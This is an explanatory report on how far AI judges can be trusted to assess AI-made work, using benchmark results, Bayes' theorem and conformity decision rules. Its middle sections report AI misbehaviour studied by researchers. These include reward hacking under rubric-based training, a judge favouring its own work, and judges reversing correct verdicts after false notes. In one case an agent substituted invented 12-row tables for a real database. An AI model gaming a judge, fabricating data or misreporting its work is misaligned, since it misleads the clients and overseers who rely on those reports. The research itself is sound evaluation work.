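| Work by | Passed by people | Passed by the judge | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
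| The four earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The Center gives no sample sizes, but the percentages for the newer models all match whole numbers of projects out of 240, the size of the benchmark, so the judge probably assessed every project. If so, it passed 45 of Opus 4.8's deliverables, while people passed 20. At least 25 of the judge's 45 passes were therefore false acceptances by the human standard, as were at least 28 of its 43 passes for GPT-5.5. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates.

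The judge did much better at ranking the models, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its order and the human one. The Center therefore considers it useful for tracking relative progress but not a substitute for people when measuring absolute capability. However, the two newer models were clearly better than the rest, which made a high correlation easier to reach. If the correlation covers the six models named, a judge that put those two on top and otherwise ordered the models at random would average about 0.69.

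### What a matching pass rate leaves open

Two assessors can pass the same number of deliverables without passing the same ones. Before the newer models arrived, the judge seemed well calibrated because it passed about as much work as people did. If each of the four earlier systems attempted all 240 projects, people passed about 32 of 960 deliverables. A judge could match that rate by passing 32 entirely different ones, and every one of its passes would be wrong.

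Three quantities determine a judge's pass rate, q. Let p be the share of the work that truly conforms, s the chance that the judge passes a conforming deliverable, and f the chance that it passes one that doesn't conform. The judge's passes come partly from the conforming share, p, and partly from the rest, 1 − p, so

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

The Center matched q to the human rate, which fixed one number but left two others unknown. All three judges below would have passed 3.3% of the earlier work.

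| Conforming work passed (s) | Other work passed (f) | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | Never wrong |
| 50% | 1.7% | Misses half the good work and passes as many bad deliverables as it misses |
| 3.3% | 3.3% | Picks at random |

The equation also limits how much the pass rate can rise when the work improves. It can be rearranged as q = f + (s − f)·p, so if s and f stay the same, a rise in p raises q by s − f times as much. Since s and f are probabilities, s − f can't exceed 1, so the judge's pass rate can't rise by more percentage points than the share of conforming work does.

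The share of projects that human assessors passed rose by 5 points between the earlier systems and Opus 4.8. An AI judge that started with a pass rate of about 3% could therefore have reached at most about 8%, but it reached 18.8%. The Center does not make this calculation, which uses its figures and treats the human verdicts as correct. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because at a pass rate of 8% the judge would pass about 19 of 240 projects, give or take 4, and it passed 45.

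The judge's error rates must therefore have been different for the newer work. On the earlier work, f was at most about 3%, since the judge passed only 3% of all deliverables. Even if the judge passed every conforming deliverable in the newer work, f was at least 11% for Opus 4.8 and at least 12% for GPT-5.5.

This could happen without any change to the judge, because f is an average over different kinds of bad work. Suppose a judge passes 1% of obvious failures, such as corrupted files, and 30% of polished work with a hidden fault. Then f is about 3% if 7% of the bad work is polished, and about 12% if 38% is. The Center's own explanation fits this pattern. Proper assessment requires operating professional software well, which today's agents do badly, so a judge tends to miss faults like GPT-5.5's substituted bathroom render.

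Human evaluators might instead have become too strict. For this to explain the whole gap, they would have had to wrongly reject more than half of Opus 4.8's acceptable work. A second panel could check whether they were too strict by reviewing the deliverables on which the evaluators and the judge disagreed.

### Correcting a pass rate

If someone knows s and f, they can solve the equation for the true share of conforming work:

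p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. When METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for noise in the maintainers' decisions, it in effect used this formula with s = 0.68 and f = 0, which assumes that maintainers never accept a patch below the project's standard.

| If maintainers accept this share of substandard patches | A 34% acceptance rate becomes |
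| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 29% |

Maintainers do sometimes merge bad code, so METR's adjusted figures are probably somewhat generous to the models, by an amount that depends on f.

The correction can also make an estimate worse if the error rates were measured on different work from the work being judged. Suppose the Center had found that its judge passed half of the conforming work by earlier systems and 1.7% of the nonconforming work, as in the second row of the earlier table. Those rates would change Opus 4.8's pass rate from 18.8% to 35%. The uncorrected figure would have been closer to the 8.3% that people passed.

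### Judges that disagree about the level

K-Bench similarly found that AI judges agreed more on how models ranked than on how high they should score. Three AI judges from different companies scored the same 1,602 runs by nine models and put the models in nearly the same order. But GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 22.2% of the runs would fully satisfy the scientist who had sent the request, while Qwen3.8-Max judged that 48.9% would. GPT-5.6 Sol gave no model an average of at least 8, the level for acceptable work, while the other two judges gave two models an average that high. No human scored the runs, so it is unknown which judge was closest to a scientist's standard.

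A majority vote does not solve this. When two judges accepted a run and one rejected it, GPT-5.6 Sol was the one that rejected it 93% of the time. The majority verdict therefore mostly reflects the other two judges' more lenient standard, which may or may not be the right one.

Two of the judges also scored their own work. To look for self-preference, Brueckner and colleagues measured how much higher each of them scored its own work than other models' work, then subtracted the same difference in the other judges' scores. This corrects for both the judge's strictness and the real quality of its work. Grok 4.5 gave itself a negligible extra 0.11 points out of 10, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself an extra 0.83, about twice the gap between first and second place. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the only judge to rank itself first. The researchers had removed the models' names, but a judge might still respond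 to a familiar style. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol and the other judges had a real difference of opinion about quality.

An AI judge may give the same response different scores on different runs. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 openly available models rate responses to 5,000 requests, ten times each, without a reference answer. The most consistent models gave their most common score on 70% to 80% of runs, while some did so on only 40% to 50%. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale. Some strong judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to responses that had lost a comparison with another response. On a five-point scale, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the winning response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in 42.5%.

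Their remedy for the randomness is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of drawing a single score. If the model assigns a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the rating is 4.4 every time. This and a related method improved average accuracy at picking the better response by up to five percentage points. A repeatable rating can still be wrong. The models tested were also older and smaller than the Center's judge, so newer ones may be more consistent.

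Giving the judge a reference work can reduce the bunching of scores. *QUEST* (2026), which trains AI agents to write research reports, has its judge score a reference report against the same rubric as the agent's report. Without the reference, about half the reports scored close to 1, the maximum. But a reference does not guarantee a sensible threshold for passing work. The Center's judge could open the professional's deliverable for every project and still passed far too much.

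### When someone tells the judge the answer

A judge often receives more than the work, such as a supplier's note saying that everything is finished or an earlier reviewer's "approved" mark on the file. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested whether such claims sway judges that can check the facts for themselves. They gave four AI judges access to the agent's full log and to tools such as database queries. All the tasks had answers that a program could verify, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

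Each judge first assessed the work without a note. The researchers then added a note in which a "domain expert" confidently contradicted that verdict, finding either that the agent had met all the requirements or that it had left some unmet, so the note was false whenever the verdict was correct. They ran each condition three times and used the majority verdict. False notes overturned 38% of Opus 4.7's correct verdicts and 11% of Sonnet 4.6's, with the other two judges in between.

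The table separates the two directions and combines the judges.

| Tasks | Good work failed after a claim of failure | Bad work passed after a claim of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| File systems | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 21% | 36% |

Claims of failure did more damage than claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks. The last column matters more to a client worried about a supplier's assurances, and its figures are far from zero. In one case, an agent was asked to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up tables with 12 rows instead. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, detected the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. With a note claiming success, it looked only at the 12-row tables, treated the invented data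 as a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges did the same checks as before, reached the right conclusion in their written reasoning, and then gave the note's verdict instead, so stopping early like this was not their main problem. They also reversed more often in longer investigations.

The wording and source of a note affected how much it influenced the judge. In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, notes that asserted a fault had two to three times the effect of notes that asked the judge to check for one, and "definitely" had nearly three times the effect of "possibly". An expert's claim had about twice the effect of one from another AI judge. Even a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work led the judge to reverse about one in ten correct verdicts.

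The best of four simple remedies was a one-line instruction to treat any earlier verdict as unreliable and to rely on the evidence. It cut harmful reversals by Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones, in which a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues warn that these figures are optimistic, because whoever wrote the instruction knew what kind of note to expect.

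The notes in this experiment named an independent expert, and a supplier's own assurance might carry less weight. But requirements that need judgement give a judge more room to reinterpret what it finds. Where possible, whoever runs the judge should withhold earlier verdicts and the supplier's claims of success until the judge has recorded its own findings.

### When the producer learns from the judge

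A supplier can use the judge's verdicts to revise its drafts or train its model. Suppose none of a supplier's drafts conform and the judge passes 5% of such drafts. If the judge's errors were independent from one draft to the next, the chance that at least one of 20 drafts would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A supplier who submits drafts until one passes therefore faces a much weaker test than one who submits a single draft, even if the supplier doesn't intend to cheat.

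Training has a similar effect on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Points the judge awards by mistake count as much as points it awards correctly, so if some mistakes are easier to trigger than real improvements are to make, the model will learn to trigger them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A reference panel of three frontier models also scored the responses, but its scores did not influence the training. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge counted as newly met were rejected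 by all three panel members.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, though the panel isn't a perfect standard. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge also got worse after step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

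About a third of the judges' mistakes came from criteria with several parts, where the judge gave credit even though the response met only some of them. For example, a judge might pass a film that shows pruning when the criterion requires both pruning and stump removal. In other cases, the judge credited a claim that the response implied but never made, or accepted something that was only on roughly the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

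A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Even with the stronger judge, assessors given the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while those without it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger split in medical consultations. Training raised coverage of the required content by five points, but appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its original level. Without a rubric, one AI assessor preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs and another in nearly all of them. If a supplier trained a model on a rubric that rewarded every mention of safety, insurance and tidiness, its films might likewise mention all three in every scene and bore viewers.

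To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another company score the responses every 20 training steps, alongside the training judge. A fixed bias in either judge can't make one score rise while the other falls. This also follows from the pass-rate equation, since a judge with constant error rates and s greater than f passes more work only if more of it conforms. When the scores move apart, the training judge may be making more mistakes, or the two judges may be responding to different qualities. People would have to look at the work to find out which.

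Most of these checks compare one AI judge with another, but *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to build educational web pages, compared its automated training score with human ratings. On 128 pages, the automated score averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human ratings averaged 0.25. The automated score was sometimes lower than the human ratings, because a page that failed a basic check received zero, whereas people gave some credit for the parts that worked. This is good evidence that the automated score was too high overall, but a single pair of averages can't show whether the gap grew during training.

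In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from models undergoing reinforcement learning, without knowing the model, the training step or the AI judge's score. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for the judge and 0.81 for the researchers). It tended to rate some responses as less harmful than the researchers did, so they used it to track changes in harmfulness during training but not to measure absolute levels. A different judge supplied the training rewards, so the result is encouraging for AI judges kept out of training but is little evidence about judges that supply the rewards.

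### Tools, examples and fresh human samples

Giving an AI judge the files and the right software lets it find faults that no description of the work would reveal. Neither the Center nor Brueckner and colleagues report results for the same judge without the files, so it is unclear how much access improves its verdicts. Even with this access, the Center's judge passed more than twice as much of the newer work as people did.

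Examples scored by people have a clearer effect. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first turns a rubric into a fixed checklist, so that the judge does not reinterpret it for every text. The judge must support its answers with evidence from the text, and a program checks that evidence where it can. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts then converts the results to the human scorers' scale.

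The table shows how closely GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human scores. The measure is a version of kappa that gives larger disagreements between scores more weight.

| Texts | Judge alone | Judge adjusted with 200 human scores | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
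| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Adjusting the scores helped on all four kinds of text, but the full method helped more, so the checklist and the evidence accounted for much of the gain. Summaries were the weakest case. With only 100 human scores, the full method did worse on them than the simple adjustment, and with two other judge models it was not the best of the methods tested. The texts were also short and the judge models older, so the results may not carry over to a judge that has to inspect a film or a 3D model.

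Another approach is to show the judge one expert-scored response to the same task before it scores a new one. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Xpertbench* for professional tasks in fields such as law and finance. The judge's agreement with experts exceeded its disagreement by 52 percentage points, so it agreed at most 76% of the time. They say this was significantly better than a judge without examples, but the main text gives no figure for that judge, so readers can't tell how much the example helped.

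Examples also go out of date. Hong and colleagues warn that their method may need new human scores when the distribution of scores changes, and the Center's threshold failed on work by newer models. The most direct remedy is to have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts on the new work, including some of its failures. If people accept a share v of the work that the judge passed and a share m of the work that it failed, the true pass rate is

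p = q·v + (1 − q)·m.

Unlike the earlier correction, this formula uses no error rates from older work. For Opus 4.8, people could check all 45 deliverables that the judge passed and a random 60 of the 195 that it failed, for a total of 105 instead of 240. Even if they accepted none of the 60, nearly 5% of all the failed deliverables could still be acceptable, which would raise Opus 4.8's pass rate by up to four points. Checking 120 of the failed deliverables would roughly halve that margin, but people would then have to check 165 of the 240.

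## Deciding whether to accept one piece of work

Human evaluators passed about 16% of Fable 5's work on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026. That figure is an average over 240 projects, so it does not show whether any one of them is excellent or unusable. The Skyline film was one of those projects, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that Fable 5's version would not pass as finished work.

### Choosing a base rate

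Before anyone has looked at the owner's film, his best estimate of the chance that it meets the specification is the base rate, the share of comparable deliverables that do. The benchmark's pass rate can still give him that figure, but only if its projects resemble his job.

The freelancers who did the original work also supplied the briefs and input files. Mazeika and colleagues say this ensured the agents had enough information, so an owner who writes a vaguer brief should start with an estimate below 16%. Mazeika and colleagues also left out jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, so the 16% doesn't indicate how agents would do on a contract that pays for new customers. The Center gave each agent up to 24 hours, professional software and a critic. A supplier who types the brief into a chat window and sends on the first result will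 probably do worse.

The kind of work matters too, so a pass rate for animation alone would fit the job better, but it would rest on far fewer projects. If the benchmark had 12 animations and the model passed two, the rate would be 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 48%. The owner has to choose between this more relevant rate and a more precise one based on a mix of projects.

Passing simple checks raises the chance that a deliverable is acceptable, but that chance stays low. In the first round of results, 17.6% of AI deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. Suppose all of those failed, and a client has confirmed that his file opens and has no missing parts. The chance that his deliverable is acceptable would then rise from a base rate of 2.5%, the best at the time, to between 3.9% and 5.4%, depending on how many deliverables had both faults.

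### Adding an assessor's verdict

Bayes' theorem combines the base rate, p, with what an assessor finds. As before, s and f are her chances of passing a conforming and a nonconforming film. If she passes this film, the probability that it conforms is

P(conforms | pass) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

We set s to 68%, the share of already merged patches that software maintainers accepted in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). We assume f is 10%, since METR did not measure how often maintainers accept substandard work. Both numbers are stand-ins, because METR studied reviews of software, not films.

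Out of 1,000 similar films, 160 would conform and 840 would not. The assessor would pass about 109 of the 160 and 84 of the 840, so about 56% of the 193 films she passed would conform. Her approval raises the probability that the film conforms from 16% to 56%, a large change, but the owner would be wrong to treat the film as sound.

A supplier could truthfully advertise that this assessor stops 90% of bad films, even though 44% of the films she passes are bad. A client with a single film needs the second figure, which the OIML guide calls the *specific consumer's risk*, meaning the probability that a particular accepted item does not conform.

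The answer depends heavily on f, the share of nonconforming films that the assessor passes, and f has the least evidence behind it of all the numbers used. If f is 5%, a film she approves has a 72% chance of conforming, but if f is 20%, the chance falls to 39%.

Suppose a second assessor, with the same error rates, also passes the film. If her mistakes are independent of the first assessor's, she would pass about 74 of the 109 conforming films and 8 of the 84 others, so the probability that the film conforms is about 90%. If she fails it instead, the probability falls to 32%.

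| Base rate | After one favourable verdict | After two independent ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% (best system, October 2025) | 15% | 54% |
| 16% (Fable 5, July 2026) | 56% | 90% |
| 40% (a hypothetical stronger system) | 82% | 97% |

The same two approvals therefore justify much less confidence in work from a weak system than from a strong one. Requiring both would also pass only 46% of conforming films. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts would pass 76% of conforming films, and about 84% of the films that passed would conform.

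### When assessors make the same mistakes

A bad film that fools one assessor is often more likely than other bad films to fool the next, but the 90% was calculated as if it weren't. For example, two people who work from a rubric that leaves out trust will both overlook it, and two AI judges that can't operate 3D software will both miss a malformed model behind an attractive picture.

In a simple model, the second assessor's verdict repeats the first's for a share c of films and is independent for the rest. The chance that both pass a conforming film is then s·(c + (1 − c)·s). For a nonconforming film, f replaces s. The share c is also the correlation between their verdicts on films of the same status.

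| Correlation (c) | Probability of conformance after two favourable verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.15 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 1 | 56% |

Even a weak correlation between the assessors makes two approvals much less convincing, because they are convincing mainly when a nonconforming film rarely gets both. Independent assessors would both pass 1% of nonconforming films, but with a correlation of 0.5 they would both pass 5.5%.

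Adding assessors doesn't help with a fault that all of them miss. Suppose 5% of nonconforming films contain such a fault, and a panel is so large that its majority is right about every other film. If 16% of all films conform, only 79% of the films the panel passed would conform. Having assessors check different things would help more. One could open the project file, another could watch the film with the sound on, and someone who knows tree work could check the safety scenes.

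The Center does not report how often two AI judges miss the same fault. Until somebody measures that for the kind of work in question, a client should have at most 90% confidence in two such approvals, given these error rates.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 56% or 90% is enough depends on what each mistake would cost. Let A be the cost of false acceptance and R the cost of false rejection, each counted as the loss compared with making the right decision about the same film. If the film conforms with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·A and rejecting it has an expected cost of p·R. Accepting is cheaper when

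p > A / (A + R).

If false acceptance and false rejection are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If false acceptance is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. This threshold serves the same purpose as the guard band for the metal rod.

Suppose broadcasting a bad film would cost Skyline $800 and rejecting a good one would cost $200 in delay. After one favourable verdict, the expected cost is about $349 for accepting and $113 for rejecting, so the owner should not accept yet. After two independent favourable verdicts, it is about $82 for accepting and $180 for rejecting, so he should accept.

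The costs vary with the job, even for identical work. If the animator will fix any fault within a day for free, sending back a good film does little harm, so R is small and the threshold rises. If the broadcast is tonight and the alternative is an empty slot, R is large and the threshold falls. Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules* notes that ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, recognises that no single decision rule suits every statement of conformity.

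The owner can also put off the decision. In a UKAS example, a laboratory accepts an electronic component if its conformance probability is at least 95%, rejects it at 90% or below, and otherwise sets it aside as "undetermined". For the Skyline film, the probability is 56% after one approval, which is a good reason to ask for a second opinion. If the first assessor had failed the film, the probability would be about 6%, and an independent approval afterwards would raise it only to 32%, so the owner could reject the film without paying anyone else.

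At these costs, a second independent assessor would reduce the expected loss from $113 to $71, so her opinion is worth up to $42. A cheaper but weaker opinion may be unable to change the decision, which would make it worth nothing. For a pass from the second assessor to raise the probability that the film conforms from 56% to 80%, she must be at least 3.1 times as likely to pass a conforming film as a nonconforming one.

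The Center's AI judge might not meet that condition. It passed about 45 Opus 4.8 deliverables, and its approval was strong enough only if those included at least 10 of the 20 that people passed. The Center does not report how many of those 20 the judge passed.

### Combining the criteria

So far the assessor has given one verdict on the whole film. If she judges each criterion separately, her errors accumulate. Suppose a film must meet all 20 criteria in its specification, and she has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each criterion it meets. If her errors are independent, she will reject about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) of the films that meet every criterion.

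To pass 90% of conforming films, she would have to keep her error rate below about 0.5% per criterion. Her errors may overlap, for example if she watches a damaged copy and wrongly fails the film on several criteria. If all her errors fell on the same films, 95% of conforming films would pass.

She could instead add up the points or require only the essential criteria. The next table compares the three rules for 20 criteria of equal weight, seven of them essential. The calculations assume that she wrongly fails a met criterion 5% of the time and wrongly passes an unmet one 10% of the time, again independently. Under the points rule, the work needs at least 17 passes out of 20.

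| The film | All 20 must pass | At least 17 of 20 | All seven essentials must pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meets everything | 36% pass | 98% pass | 70% pass |
| Misses one preference | 4% | 94% | 70% |
| Misses one essential requirement | 4% | 94% | 7% |

Judging by the total score rejects few good films, but it accepts nearly every film that lacks an essential, such as the client's voiceover. The strictest rule catches those films, but it also rejects most good ones and treats a missed preference as seriously as a missed requirement. Requiring only the essentials is the most sensible rule, though it still rejects 30% of fully conforming films.

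A second assessor could independently recheck each essential requirement that the first assessor fails, with the failure counting only if both agree. This would raise the share of fully conforming films that pass to 98%, but it would also raise the share of films that pass despite missing an essential requirement from 7% to 19%. Whether the recheck is worthwhile depends on how serious each type of error is and how many conforming and nonconforming films the client expects to receive.

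The same arithmetic applies to the assessor's confidence. If she is 95% sure that the film meets each of seven requirements, and the doubts are independent, she should be only 70% sure that it meets them all. To be 80% sure overall, she would need to be about 97% sure of each. Whether or not the doubts are independent, her overall confidence can't exceed her confidence in the requirement she is least sure of. If she is 75% sure that the film meets the requirement about trust, finding that the running time is perfect can't make her 80% sure of the whole film.

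### Whether such a probability means anything

A sceptic can object that in a borderline case, such as a soft gradient in flat design, there may be no fact about whether the work conforms, and so nothing for a 70% probability to describe. If the standard is the owner's own taste, the sceptic may also say that there is nothing for anyone else to be uncertain about.

The second complaint is easier to answer. When the owner sees the film, he will either say he is satisfied or he won't, so an animator who knows the owner's earlier choices can predict his response and then check the prediction. A forecast about homeowners' trust also has a definite meaning once the client says which homeowners he means and how he would measure the change.

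Vagueness is harder to deal with. Laboratories have a related problem with tests that depend on someone's eye. UKAS gives the example of an inspector who decides whether a cloth has faded mildly, moderately or strongly. It says that calculating a measurement uncertainty for "moderate" is neither meaningful nor possible, so the laboratory instead tells the client how often the inspector misclassifies reference samples. This requires somebody to have already decided how each reference sample should be classified, and for a cloth on the border between mild and moderate, that decision may be as arbitrary as the inspector's.

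A better reply is to ask for the probability of an event that someone can observe. The client can name a panel, such as three working animators who have read the brief and watched the whole film, and ask how likely it is that at least two would pass it, rather than whether the gradient is really flat design. An assessor can then check her forecasts against the panel's votes.

Bayes' theorem applies to this question unchanged, provided the base rate and the error rates refer to the same panel's verdicts. The 16% is already based on a panel's verdicts, because a project counts as a success on the Remote Labor Index when most of its three evaluators pass it. METR's 68% likewise comes from comparing one group's decisions with those their projects had made earlier. Neither figure measures conformance independently of anyone's judgement.

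But even if the panel has a 95% chance of approving the film, the chance that the film meets its specification may be lower. If all three animators would overlook a missing helmet, an assessor who notices it should still forecast a pass, even though the film breaks a custom of the tree trade. Another panel might vote differently, so a supplier who chooses the members can raise the probability of approval without improving the film. A majority vote also doesn't show how close the decision was, since two votes out of three and three out of three both count as approval.

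The costs also change. The $800 was the loss from showing a film that damages the firm, but accepting a film that the panel would have rejected may cost nothing if customers like it. The client therefore has to estimate the cost again before using the 80% threshold. Unless the contract makes the panel's verdict binding, the forecast doesn't cover everything that decides whether he has to pay.

For a borderline style, the probability is therefore useful for planning, such as deciding whether to pay for a revision before the panel meets, but it doesn't make a vague requirement precise. The client could avoid the problem more easily by agreeing beforehand that borderline cases pass, or by saying in the brief whether gradients are allowed.

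### A model conformance statement

UKAS's sample report on the faded cloth lists each measured condition with its uncertainty, then gives the inspector's classification with her error rate in a proficiency test. A statement for the Skyline advertisement can follow the same pattern, separating what the assessors verified from what they judged. The film, assessors and findings in the statement below are imaginary.

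| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Work | Skyline Tree Services advertisement, version 3: final video and project file, made by an AI model |
| Specification | The client's brief, with his written answers that "about 60 seconds" means 57 to 63 seconds and that smooth transitions are a preference |
| Assessors | A, an animator, and B, a tree surgeon. Skyline pays both. Neither saw the supplier's covering message or the other's verdict before recording her own |
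| Decision rule | Accept if all seven essential requirements pass and the probability that the film meets them all is at least 80%. Reject if one fails and a second look confirms it. Otherwise, undetermined |

**Requirements verified**

| Requirement | Finding | Method | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 to 63 seconds long | Met: 61.2 seconds | A read the running time from the file | Less than 0.1 seconds either way |
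| Client's voiceover plays in full | Met | A compared the soundtrack with the client's recording | Negligible |

**Requirements judged**

| Requirement | Verdict | Assessor | Standard | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures fit the words | Met | A | A homeowner watching once | The longest lag is 0.3 seconds, which a film editor might notice |
| 2D flat design | Met | A | Ordinary usage among animators | One sky has a soft gradient, and some animators would object |
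| Explains the four services | Met | A, after three people outside the trade watched the film | A first-time viewer | Two viewers described all four services, but one left out stump removal |
| Safe working | Met | B | Usual protective gear in the trade | Small: B checked every climbing and cutting scene |
| Builds trust in the brand | Met, as a forecast | A | At least two of three owners of local firms would expect homeowners to trust Skyline more | Such panels agreed with 30 of A's last 40 passes on AI-made advertisements. Nobody has tested homeowners |
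| Smooth transitions (preference) | One abrupt cut | A | The client's stated preference | Does not affect the decision |

The conclusion is **undetermined**. The film meets both verified requirements, and the assessors found all five essential judged requirements met. A's record supports a probability of about 75% that the film meets the trust requirement, so the probability that the whole film meets its specification can't be higher than that, and the client asked for 80%. With only 40 films in the record, A's true rate could be from about 59% to 87%. Showing the film to three owners of local firms would settle the trust requirement as defined above, but would leave the smaller doubts about style and the explanation of the services. It would also not show whether homeowners trust Skyline more after watching.
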